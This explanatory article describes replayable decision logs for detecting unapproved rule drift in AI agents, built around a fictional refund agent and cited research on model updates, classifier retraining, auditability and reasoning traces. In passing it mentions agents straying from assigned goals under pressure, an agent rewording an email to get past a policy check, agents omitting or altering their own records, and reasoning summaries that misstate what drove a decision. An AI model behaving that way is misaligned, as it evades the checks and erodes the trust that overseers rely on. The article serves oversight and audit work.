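# Replayable logs as a way to detect rule drift in AI agents

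## What rule drift is and how replay can reveal it

Rule drift is a change that nobody decided on or approved in how an AI agent treats the same cases over time. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. What it does depends on the model, on other models that score its inputs, and on a set of written rules. Different people, often at different companies, can change each of these. So an agent may give one customer a refund for a broken lamp in January and refuse another customer with the same claim in March, even though nobody decided to make refunds stricter.

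A replayable log is one way to catch rule drift. It records the agent's actions in enough detail that someone can later rerun an action, exactly as it happened or with one part swapped for a newer version. If the same case keeps getting a different result under the newer version, the agent's treatment of that case has changed, and someone can ask who approved the change.

### A refund agent

In this fictional example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's language model reads each request, looks up the order, and proposes paying in full, paying part, or refusing. A fraud classifier gives the request a score from 0 to 1. A classifier is a model that gives an input or a proposed action a label or score. Software usually compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off at which the treatment changes. Under the shop's rules, a request goes to a person if the refund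 is above $200 or the score is at least 0.80, the shop's threshold. The agent settles the rest alone.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies the rules. The rule bundle is the complete, versioned set of instructions in force at one time: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message), policy rules, thresholds, tool permissions and default settings. The $200 limit and the 0.80 threshold belong to the bundle. The classifier is separate because it only produces the score, and the bundle determines how the agent handles it.

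### Where drift comes from

The first source of rule drift is a model update. The shop rents its model from a provider and calls it by name, and one day the provider puts a new version behind that name. A customer whose $60 parcel came four days late used to get a full refund; the new version proposes $20, though the shop has changed nothing. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe providers changing a model's weights, its safety policies and the software that serves it, all behind an unchanged address. Some providers deliberately reuse a name for new versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has kept the name deepseek-chat available since May 2024 while updating the model behind it several times, as Abraham and Bucknall report in *Silent Updates* (2026). It is harder to tell whether an update caused a single incident. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues,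 a Claude model wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Classifier tuning is a second source of rule drift. Suppose the shop's fraud vendor retrains its classifier on recent fraud. A $150 request that used to score 0.74 now scores 0.83 and goes to a person, although the threshold hasn't changed. A request that rises from 0.20 to 0.29 is treated as before, so this kind of drift affects only cases near the threshold. Vendors announce such changes in general terms. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, which classifies harmful content, and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.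 Thresholds can also change automatically. *Risk setting and risk controls*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a control that temporarily blocks more payments when Stripe's systems detect a wave of fraud, then returns to the default. A merchant who turned that control on did, in a sense, approve the change, but unless a log records the threshold in force at the time, nobody can later explain why one customer's payment failed and a similar one went through an hour later.

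The third source is an unreviewed rule edit. During a holiday backlog, a support manager at the shop raises the $200 limit to $500 to clear the queue, and nobody changes it back. In February the agent pays a $350 refund that a person should have checked. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists similar causes in its guidance for people who run agents, *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*: a manual tweak in one environment, a safety setting that someone changed during an incident, and an experiment that nobody reverted. AWS also warns against treating system prompts as low-risk text that can skip approval.

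A public case occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat. Someone had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

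Review does not settle the matter, though, because people approve edits and drift concerns effects. The best-documented example is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, about the company's coding agent. Anthropic had made three changes in March and April:

- It lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. This was deliberate, and Anthropic told users about it.
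- It shipped an efficiency measure with a bug. The measure should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour; instead it cleared reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- It added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

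Only the bug was an accident in the ordinary sense. The prompt line also counts as drift under the definition above, because it made the agent write worse code and nobody had decided that it should. The lower reasoning setting is more arguable, since Anthropic knew of a slight loss of quality and accepted it. None of the changes affected the model's own interface. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation.

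### Telling drift from other changes

It helps to write the agent's behaviour as a function. For any one action,

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*, *m*, *k*, *b*, *ε*)

where *y* is the outcome, *x* the case (this customer, this order, this request), *c* the context (whatever else the model sees, such as earlier messages, retrieved documents or notes from past sessions), *m* the model, *k* the classifier, *b* the rule bundle and *ε* chance. The harness is *f* itself. It needs a version like everything else, as Anthropic's bug shows.

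Rule drift is an unapproved change in *f*, *m*, *k* or *b* that alters *y* for the same *x* and *c*. Two other things look like rule drift from the outside.

An agent's decisions can shift because the incoming cases have changed, even if its rule has not. Statisticians have long distinguished these two kinds of change. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) defines real concept drift as a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each outcome given the input, while the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), stays the same. In virtual drift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), a paper on estimating flow in oil and gas wells, gives an example of each and notes that they can't be told apart by looking at *y* alone.

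The refund agent has the same problem. Say that in January it proposes 1,000 refunds and 150 of them go to a person. In March it again proposes 1,000, and 220 go to a person. Perhaps the shop has started to sell dearer goods. Perhaps the vendor has retrained the classifier. The totals are identical either way:

| | January | March, if goods got dearer | March, if the classifier changed |
|---|---|---|---|
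| Refunds above $200 | 100 | 170 | 100 |
| Refunds of $200 or less, score 0.80 or more | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Sent to a person | 150 | 220 | 220 |
| January's cases run on March's version, sent to a person | | 150 | 220 |

The first two rows hint at drift, but a rise in high scores could also mean that more fraudsters had started writing in. The last row, which comes from replay, shows whether the agent itself has changed. Replay runs the same cases through each version of the agent, so a change in customers can't explain a difference in the results.

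Goal drift, in which an agent loses its aim within one long task, can also be mistaken for rule drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Forty messages into an argument about a missing parcel, the refund agent might be trying mainly to calm the customer and have stopped applying the returns policy. Here *m*, *k* and *b* have not changed, but the context *c* has grown, and the same version behaves differently at message forty than at message one.

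Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a simulated fund whose agent was told to maximise profit while messages pressed it to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini held to the goal, apart from small fluctuations. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed, several that had previously held to the goal kept straying from it. For detecting rule drift, this is mostly a warning about *c*, because a replay that includes the customer's last message but not the thirty-nine before it tests a different case.

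Stored notes matter in the same way. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls on one scenario with and without memories from earlier sessions, and counts how many important settings in those calls get worse. This comparison uses the same logic as replay, changing only *c*.

*ε* arises because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same version can treat the same case differently from one run to the next. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports repeated runs of an unchanged financial research agent against 149 pass-or-fail criteria. Between consecutive runs, 15 to 28 of the criteria flipped, or roughly 10% to 19%. Total scores changed much less because flips in opposite directions cancel. Two consecutive runs scored 116 and 109, a difference of only 7. The flip rate between runs of one unchanged version is the noise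 floor, and a difference between two versions means little unless it is clearly above that floor.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, turn the comparison into a single number. Let *g* be the system before an update, taken as a function from requests to outcomes, and *g′* the system after it. Their drift statistic is

*D* = Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *g′*(*x*)]

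which is the chance that the two versions disagree about a request drawn from those the system receives. In practice one estimates it as the flip rate, the share of test cases whose outcome differs between versions. If the retrained classifier explains March, at least 70 of January's 1,000 cases must flip, so *D* is at least 7%. Abbas and colleagues are modest about what this shows. An update may flip cases for the better. And *D* depends on what counts as an outcome: if the shop records only "paid" or "refused", a refund that shrinks from $60 to $20 does not register.

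### Why an ordinary log will not do

Most software already keeps a log of times, inputs and outputs. The shop's log might show that at 14:07 on 3 March, a customer wrote "lamp arrived broken, please refund $150" and the agent sent the request to a person. In January, the agent had paid the refund when a customer sent the same message about the same lamp.

The difference could have several causes. The score may have crossed 0.80 because the vendor retrained the classifier, or because this customer has made six claims since Christmas. Someone may have lowered the threshold, or a new model may have added the postage and proposed $210. The line in the log is consistent with all of these. Running the text through the agent again can't show which is responsible, because the rerun uses today's model, classifier, rules and customer history. Any of these could explain a different answer, and even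 a matching answer could mean that two changes cancelled out.

Unchanged outputs don't prove stability either. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper about agents in banks, points out that an agent's outputs can stay the same while its reasoning shifts to a different justification. A log of outputs alone would show no change until a new kind of case exposed the shift.

The context, the versions, and what each component returned are missing, which is everything on the right-hand side of the equation except *x*. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) attributes this to the way people build agents. They start with a chat loop, add tools, then rules, and add logging last, when they need to know what happened in production.

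### Event sourcing and record-and-replay debugging

Replayable logs draw on two older traditions in software. *Event Sourcing* (2005), by the software design writer Martin Fowler, describes the first. An event-sourced system makes every change of state through an event and stores the events in order. In Fowler's example, a simple ship-tracking program stores only where each ship is now, while the event-sourced version also stores each arrival and departure. Anyone can then discard the current positions and rebuild them from an empty start, or stop partway to see where every ship was last Tuesday. The log is sufficient to rebuild the state because nothing changes except through an event. A plain text log would also give a history, as Fowler concedes, but without that guarantee.

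*Event Sourcing* says a system should store the responses it receives from outside services so that a replay can reuse them. If a program looked up an exchange rate on 5 December, a replay on 20 December needs the 5 December rate. The refund agent's fraud score should be stored for the same reason. Fowler also suggests running real past events through an upgraded system before it goes live, to check that the results are as expected. Applied to an agent, this is nearly a test for rule drift.

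The second tradition is debugging. Some bugs disappear when a programmer tries to reproduce them, because the program's timing or inputs differ on each run. *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux) surveys early methods that trace one run and use the trace to control a second. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes RR, a tool that began at Mozilla as a way to debug the Firefox browser. RR records only what enters the program from outside, plus anything unpredictable within it, such as the moment an interruption arrives. During replay, the processor recomputes everything else, since it gives the same result from the same inputs. On important workloads such as Firefox's, recording and replay each took less than twice as long as a normal run.

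When an agent is replayed, the natural part to rerun is the harness, because its code is ordinary software. The model's replies, the classifier's scores and the tools' results come from outside the harness, so the log has to hold them. Nakajima's system works this way. It stores each model reply under a fingerprint of the request that produced it and returns the stored reply during replay. It also records changes to the agent's rules as events in the same log. *ESAA* (2026) does something similar for agents that write software, rebuilding a project's state from the first event onwards and checking that it matches.

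A programmer debugging with RR wants the replay to be identical to the original run and treats any divergence as a fault in the tool. Someone looking for rule drift needs one identical replay to show that the record is complete. After that, they deliberately replace a part in each replay and look for divergence from the original run.

### The order of work

The first step in detecting rule drift is to record each action as it happens, because nobody can recover a missing score afterwards. The second is to replay some of the records unchanged to check that they hold enough information. Every model, classifier and rule bundle also needs a version and a named approver, so that "the same agent" has a definite meaning. Investigators can then run different versions on the logged cases and compare the number of flipped decisions with the noise floor. If there are too many flips, they can trace the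 cause by swapping components one at a time. The log needs protection, since anyone who can quietly edit it can hide a change in the rules. Someone who wrote neither the log nor the rules should review both.

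## What the log must record about each action

A decision record is the set of log entries that describe one action: what the agent saw, what each component returned, which versions ran and what happened. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a record complete if a reviewer can use it alone to reconstruct a single decision, including the inputs, tool calls, output and any human actions. They surveyed research on AI trading agents and found no study that records enough to pass this test. Studies most often record the agent's own account of its reasoning and confidence, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

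### One complete record

On 12 January a customer writes to the shop that a $180 lamp arrived broken. The model looks up the order and proposes a refund of $195, because it added $15 for postage that the customer never paid. The harness blocks that refund, and the model tries again with $180. The fraud classifier gives the request a score of 0.78, which is under the 0.80 threshold, and $180 is under the $200 limit, so the agent pays without asking a person. The payment service doesn't respond to the first call, so the harness sends it again and gets a confirmation.

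An ordinary log might record all this in one line, "10:42, refunded $180". The decision record has twelve entries, each with its time and the action's identifier. Some also contain a hash, a short value that a program computes from a piece of content. If the content changes, so does the hash.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Versions | Harness 3.8.1; hash of the harness and tool code; hash of the rule bundle |
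| 2. Model call | Full request as sent: system prompt, customer's message, text of the returns policy, one memory note ("reported a broken vase in November"), definitions of four tools. Requested model: shop-model. Temperature: 0.2. Reported model: shop-model-2025-12-09. Full reply: look up order 77102 |
| 3. Order lookup | Argument: order 77102. Result: lamp, $180 paid, free delivery, arrived 4 January |
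| 4. Model call | Full request, settings and reply. Proposal: refund $195 |
| 5. Rule check | Refund $195, amount paid $180. Rule matched: no refund above the amount paid. Result: blocked |
| 6. Model call | Full request, settings and reply. Proposal: refund $180 |
| 7. Fraud classifier | Version: fraud-11. Input: account age 4 months, 3 claims, order value $180, customer's message. Raw score: 0.7800 |
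| 8. Rule check | Date 12 January, 8 days after delivery, limit 30 days. Amount $180, limit $200. Score 0.7800, threshold 0.80. Rule matched: pay without a person |
| 9. Approval | None required |
| 10. Payment, attempt 1 | Arguments: order 77102, $180, random key 7d30e1. Result: no answer within 10 seconds |
| 11. Payment, attempt 2 | Same arguments, same key. Result: refund p-5519, $180 |
| 12. Final effect | Payment company's statement of 13 January: one refund of $180 |

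### What the model saw

The shop's developers write a prompt template with blanks for details such as the customer's message and the order, and the harness fills them in. The log must record the finished text, because the template alone doesn't show whether the harness cut a long message short or left a blank empty. Anthropic's bug of early 2026, which kept clearing old reasoning from a session, was a fault of this kind, and a log of templates would not have shown it.

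Replay software may also need the whole request to find the stored reply. Nakajima's system looks up each model reply by a hash of the system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. If the log lacks any of these, a replay can't reproduce the hash, so it can't find the reply.

The log should include the text of retrieved documents, since the shop may have reworded its returns policy by March. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit trails, has a field for the sources an agent used, with a hash of each source's content. A hash alone would show that the policy had changed, but not what the model had read in January.

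A single sentence in an agent's memory can change what it does. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a framework that runs an agent repeatedly while changing one part of its harness. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections over 3,000 trials, with the same ten search results for each question. A note that the user likes to read a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

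A note in the agent's memory about a broken vase might well affect a refund. The note's text is already in the request, but the log should also record its identifier and the date it entered memory. If the note turns out to be false, the shop can find every other refund decision that used it. Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional trading agent that stores a false belief about a company on day 1 and buys that company's shares on days 3 and 5.

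Tool definitions are the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. Hagar cites experiments in which a longer or more positive description made models choose a tool more often. Suppose someone at the shop rewrites the description of the partial-refund tool, and partial refunds become more common. If the log leaves out tool definitions, it will show the same system prompt before and after the rewrite, but not what caused the increase.

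Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks its words. The best known is temperature, which gives more varied answers when it is higher. If the log doesn't record the temperature, someone who reruns a January request in March may get a different answer only because they used a different temperature.

The log must also record both the model name that the harness requested and the one that the provider reported. TRACE records both. The shop requests "shop-model" every time, so without the reported name, the log would not show a switch to a new version. The log still relies on the provider to report the name accurately.

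TRACE is a research tool, but its log is a good model for this part of the record. The log holds the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, the request as sent to the provider, all tool definitions and calls, changes to files, and how the harness selected, worded and inserted each memory. The agent can't see the logging component, so logging shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour.

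### What the classifier and the rules returned

The log must record the classifier's input, which may differ from the model's. The shop's fraud classifier, for example, receives the age of the account and the number of past claims. Without this input, nobody can run a retrained classifier on the old case. The log must also record the classifier's version. Otherwise, when two similar cases get different results, nobody can tell whether the classifier was retrained or the customer's history changed.

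Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a classifier that labels the data in Meta's systems. A field named "age", for instance, might hold a person's age or the length of time that a computer should keep a temporary file. With each label, the classifier must return a confidence score, a trace of the evidence that influenced the decision, the rule that matched (if a fixed rule made the decision), and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. In one review, Meta's staff used the stored trace and the old versions to work out exactly why a field had received its label, without running the language model again.

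Fixed rules make about 85% of these decisions, and a language model makes the rest. Both return results in the same format, so only the matched-rule field shows which one made a decision. In one deployment, a bug caused the language model to decide cases that rules should have settled. The share of cases settled by rules seemed to stop growing even as the rule set grew, which a log of labels alone would not have shown. Fixing the bug raised the share immediately.

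For the refund agent, the matched rule shows why a request went to a person. A $240 refund with a score of 0.85 meets both conditions, so the log should list every rule that matched.

The bundle hash identifies the exact set of instructions in force, if the shop keeps a copy of every bundle. Without the hash, a reader of the log can't tell whether the agent paid the $350 refund in February because someone had raised the $200 limit or because the harness had failed to apply it.

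Policy engines, programs that apply written rules for other software, already log much of this. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each entry can hold a decision identifier, the revision of the rule bundle, the input, the result and the time. It can also list the rules that evaluated successfully, if those rules have identifiers. Another field stores the results of calls that may differ between runs, such as a call to a web service. The documentation gives "decision replay" as one use for that field.

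The clock is the most common source of such differences. The shop accepts claims up to 30 days after delivery, and 8 days had passed by 12 January. A replay on 12 March that read the current date would count 67 days and refuse the refund, even though no rule had changed.

Random values cause a less obvious problem. The harness attaches a random key to each payment so that the payment service can recognise a repeated request. Nakajima's system looks up a stored tool result by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, which include this key. If the replay draws a new key, the hash changes and the replay can't find January's payment result.

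### Testing a new threshold on old scores

The log should hold the raw score as well as the verdict "below threshold", because the shop can then test a different threshold without running the classifier again. Let *a* be the refund amount, *s* the score, *L* the amount limit and *t* the threshold. A request goes to a person if

*a* > *L* or *s* ≥ *t*

Suppose the shop considers lowering *t* from 0.80 to 0.75. The requests that would newly go to a person are those with *a* ≤ $200 and a score of at least 0.75 but below 0.80, including the lamp refund (*s* = 0.78). In January, 150 of 1,000 requests went to a person. If 30 of the other 850 have scores in that range, the new threshold would send 180. The shop can work this out in a spreadsheet because the log records each score. If the log held only "below threshold", the shop couldn't tell which of the 850 would be affected.

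For replay to work in general, the classifier has to score every request. A harness might save money by skipping the classifier on requests above $200, which go to a person anyway. But then the shop can't use those requests to test a higher limit, because a $350 request under the new limit would still need a score below 0.80. Rounding scores also causes errors, since 0.796 becomes 0.80, which is no longer below the threshold.

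Meta distinguishes the raw score, the model's own estimate of its confidence, from a calibrated score, which reflects how often answers with that raw score are correct. If a harness compares the calibrated score with the threshold, the log must record both scores and the calibration version.

### What the agent did

The log must record the arguments and results of each tool call as well as the tool's name. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) examined a set of logs that didn't consistently include arguments and results. Those logs showed whether repeated runs called the same tools in the same order, but they couldn't be used to test whether the evidence supported each decision.

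The same logs also didn't distinguish the model's decisions from defaults. When the software couldn't extract a decision from the model's reply, it filled in a default, such as "investigate" for compliance cases. Repeated runs could therefore agree just because the software failed in the same way each time. A decision record should contain the full reply, the decision the software used, and a mark if that decision was a default.

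The log must record each retry as a separate entry. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, considers an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. A transcript usually can't show whether the tool ran twice or one run left two messages, or whether the payment service received and acted on the first request. In another of Jarmak's examples, an agent asks a service to create a support ticket, the service creates ticket 8421, and the agent's process dies before saving the result. If the log has separate entries for sending the request and saving the result, the missing result entry shows that the request's outcome is unknown. Someone still has to check with the service whether the ticket exists.

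The shop is in the same position after its first payment attempt, since the money may or may not have moved. The record therefore ends with the final effect, taken from the payment company's statement. Ren and colleagues give a fictional example in which a trading agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, a kind of error that the agent's own records can't reveal.

The log must also record blocked attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. After an earlier version of the email failed a policy check, the agent changed the content and got a person's approval. If the log shows only that the agent read the records and sent the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the rules. *Agentao* (2026), a harness for tool-using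 agents, therefore requires a permission entry for every attempted tool call, including those it denies.

Blocked attempts can also be an early sign of rule drift. Suppose an updated model starts trying to add postage to every refund, and the harness blocks it each time. Customers still get the right amount, so the outcomes look unchanged. If someone later removes the rule against refunding more than the customer paid, the shop immediately starts overpaying. A log of blocked attempts would have shown the change in the model weeks earlier.

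An approval entry should show who approved which action and when. The record format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also records how many times the agent has used each approval. Without that count, an agent could use one approval to make two $350 payments. The format also marks each check as deterministic or model-based. A deterministic check should give the same result in a replay, while a model-based one may not. When nobody needs to approve an action, as with the lamp, the log should still record that no approval was needed, because an empty field could also mean that the log failed to record an approval.

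Some designs leave out the model's reasoning text. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, deliberately records only the action that the model proposed.

### Rules that the log cannot settle

Nian and colleagues define auditability as whether a system's records allow someone to reconstruct its behaviour, check it against the rules and assign responsibility. They set out five dimensions of auditability.

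| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the lamp record offers |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment call, with its arguments and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The blocked $195 refund and the payment retry |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action followed the rules? | Amount, limit, score, threshold and date |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The model, the matched rule and the absence of an approver |
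| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Nothing yet: this depends on how the shop protects the log |

Under one proposal, an audit verdict has five parts, one for each dimension, and a record can fail on any one while satisfying the rest. The proposal does not claim to prove that the list is complete.

Under the first dimension they separate coverage from fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

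coverage = actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

Fidelity measures how completely the log records the actions that appear in it. For each action, the log contains some fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct it, and fidelity is the average of those fractions.

The lamp case has four actions: the order lookup, the classifier call and two payment attempts. If reconstructing each action takes five fields (name, arguments, result, time and caller), a log that holds only the four names has a coverage of 4/4 = 1 and a fidelity of 1/5 = 0.2. A log that holds only a full entry for the successful payment has a coverage of 1/4 = 0.25 and a fidelity of 1. Neither log would be enough to replay the refund, but a dashboard that reported only coverage would show a perfect score for the first.

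A missing field does the most damage when the shop tries to check a rule. Nian and colleagues consider structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "a refund above $200 needs a person's approval before payment". Checking such a rule against a log can give the result comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that the result is undecidable if a field the rule depends on is absent from every relevant log entry, because deciding the rule requires all the fields it depends on.

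For the approval rule, *F* contains the amount, the approval, the time of the approval and the time of the payment. If the shop's log has no approval field, nobody can tell from it whether any refund above $200 followed the rule. Logging more events without that field wouldn't help, and later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace.

Nian and colleagues say that this is "not a deep result", and taken literally it is a little too strict. A $180 refund complies with the approval rule whatever the log lacks, because the rule applies only above $200. A rule also isn't necessarily decidable just because each field appears somewhere in the log, which might contain an approval for one refund but not for another. Still, the proposition suggests a useful check before launch, which is to list the fields that each rule in the bundle depends on and confirm that the log will hold them each time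 the rule applies. The method doesn't extend to rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues report timings from Aegis, a gate that some of them helped build. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile was 14.7 and the 99th was 23.1. These times include text extraction, a network round trip, classification and the rule check. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second call.

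This is good evidence that a gate can record tool calls without slowing an agent noticeably, but it leaves several things untested. An Aegis record holds the tool's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision, much less than the lamp record, which includes full prompts and replies. The test made calls one after another, so it doesn't show how the gate performs when thousands arrive at once. The group tested its own tool and has not yet used the records to fully audit a deployed system with known violations. Aegis is also better at recording which component made a call than at recording the chain of agents that led to it.

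*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also finds that plain logging adds little delay. Most of the delay in its system comes from scanning content and from checks that call a model.

### A draft standard

Developers have no agreed format for decision records. Sharif (2026) proposes one in *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft is its author's own proposal, not an IETF standard. The IETF's tracker showed no publication stream or intended status for the first version, from March 2026. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a separate individual draft in progress.

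Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The model's identifier is optional. To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes of them instead. With these records alone, the shop could confirm that a saved message was the one the agent received, but it couldn't replay the refund. To do that, it would have to build a separate, access-controlled system that stores the raw inputs and outputs and links to the records, as the draft allows.

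OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software, offers common names for model calls and tool calls. But Jarmak points out that two programs can both recognize that a model call took place and still be unable to reconstruct how it changed the agent's state.

### Where to record, and when

A developer can capture these events in several places. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes an agent system with safety checks at three of them. The first is a hook in the agent's own software that intercepts every tool call before it runs. The second is a proxy, a separate server between the agent and the model provider, which scans each request and reply and can catch tool-call requests that bypass the hook. The third is a set of hooks inside the software library that an application uses to call the model, which avoids the proxy's extra network trip.

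The harness is the best main recorder for a replayable log because only it has the threshold, the matched rule and the clock value in one place. A proxy can record these only if they appear in the request. But it records exactly what the harness sent and which model the provider reported, even if a bug in the harness garbles its own log. A library hook is easy to install, but it misses any call that doesn't go through the library.

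It makes sense to log calls in both the harness and a proxy and compare the two logs. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives every tool call an operation id, a unique identifier that links the request to its record. The shop could do the same for model calls. If an id appears in the proxy's log but not in the harness's, the harness has failed to record that call. A separate recorder also guards against an agent that omits or alters its own records, and Sharif recommends one for agents above the lowest levels of trust.

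For a payment, the harness should write one entry before the call and another after it. Sharif's draft requires the earlier entry whenever a system that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk moves money. An entry written only after the call can't prove that any check came first. The harness should also save each entry to disk immediately. Jarmak warns that if a program holds entries in memory and writes them in batches, a crash can erase the entries that would explain it.

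### How much to record

A workable rule is to record everything that enters or leaves the harness, along with the inputs and result of each rule check. The harness's other internal steps can stay out of the log, as with the debugging tool RR. The log can store long recurring texts, such as the system prompt, only once and refer to them by hash in each record.

Recording only a sample of actions saves space and works well for performance monitoring. A random 1% of requests will give a good estimate of the shop's average response time, and no single request matters much.

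An audit often concerns one particular action. If a shop records a random 1% of its requests and a customer disputes a refund decision, there is a 99% chance that the decision is not in the log. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If 3 of January's 1,000 decisions broke a rule and the shop recorded a random 10%, the chance that the log contains none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%. Cases near a threshold, which are the first to flip when a classifier changes, may be almost as rare.

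Logging software can also lose records in ways that are easy to overlook. Open Policy Agent lets users discard whole categories of decisions, such as every request that the rules allowed. Without those records, a replay can't find requests that the old rules allowed but the new rules would refuse. Users can also cap the number of entries per second, and the software drops any entries over the cap. When an entry is too large, the software first removes the field that stores the results of web calls and similar functions. The entry still looks normal, but a replay may no longer be possible. By contrast, when Open Policy Agent erases a sensitive field such as a password, it lists the erased field in the entry.

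The shop has little reason to sample at its scale. If each decision record takes up 100 kilobytes, January's 1,000 requests come to about 100 megabytes. A company with millions of requests a day has a harder choice, but it can record every action and sample only when it decides which records to examine. Meta does something similar with its classifier. Every result carries its trace and versions, and a nightly process checks a sample of the decisions against human-reviewed labels.

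## What a record of the agent's reasoning can prove

Many language models write out reasoning before they reply or call a tool, and this text can suggest why they acted. For example, the refund agent might write "no receipt, so refuse" and then refuse. Whether the written reason explains the refusal depends on what kind of text the log holds and whether that reason affected the decision.

### Four things that logs call reasoning

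People use the word "reasoning" for four different records:

- The full reasoning text is everything the model wrote before its reply.
- A summary is a shorter text that the provider supplies instead.
- An encrypted or redacted block contains reasoning that only the provider can read.
- A requested explanation is the model's answer to a later question, such as "why did you refuse this refund?"

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks records of a model's reasoning by their distance from its internal computation. Each step away from that computation can lose information or distort it. A summary may drop hedging and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the agent writes "there may be a receipt in the second attachment, but I can't open it", and the summary reads "the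 customer has not provided a receipt". A shop that read only the summary would blame the customer and miss the broken file reader.

What an operator can store in late 2026 depends on the provider:

| | Full text | Summary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | No | Yes, but off by default on newer models | Yes |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | No | On request, for models that support it | Yes, by default if OpenAI doesn't store the response |
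| Google's Gemini | No | On request, but sometimes empty | Yes |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own servers | Yes | Only if the operator makes one | Not needed |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns Claude's full reasoning, and a different model writes the summary. Claude Code session logs can therefore contain a long encrypted signature but no reasoning text, as McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. OpenAI also withholds the full reasoning, and may require an organization to verify its identity before providing summaries from the latest models. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step has a signature but may lack a summary, for instance when the model reasoned very little.

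An operator can ask any model for an explanation afterwards. It is better to ask which rule and facts applied than to ask for the model's internal reasoning, because Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to put that reasoning in the answer.

Encrypted reasoning blocks let a model resume its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. They are poor evidence because the shop can't read them and an outside auditor may be unable to use them. Blocks from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that a different organization sends back.

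OpenAI and Google report how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used for reasoning, even when they hide the reasoning text. The shop should log that number with every model call.

### Whether the stated reasons moved the decision

Reasoning is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

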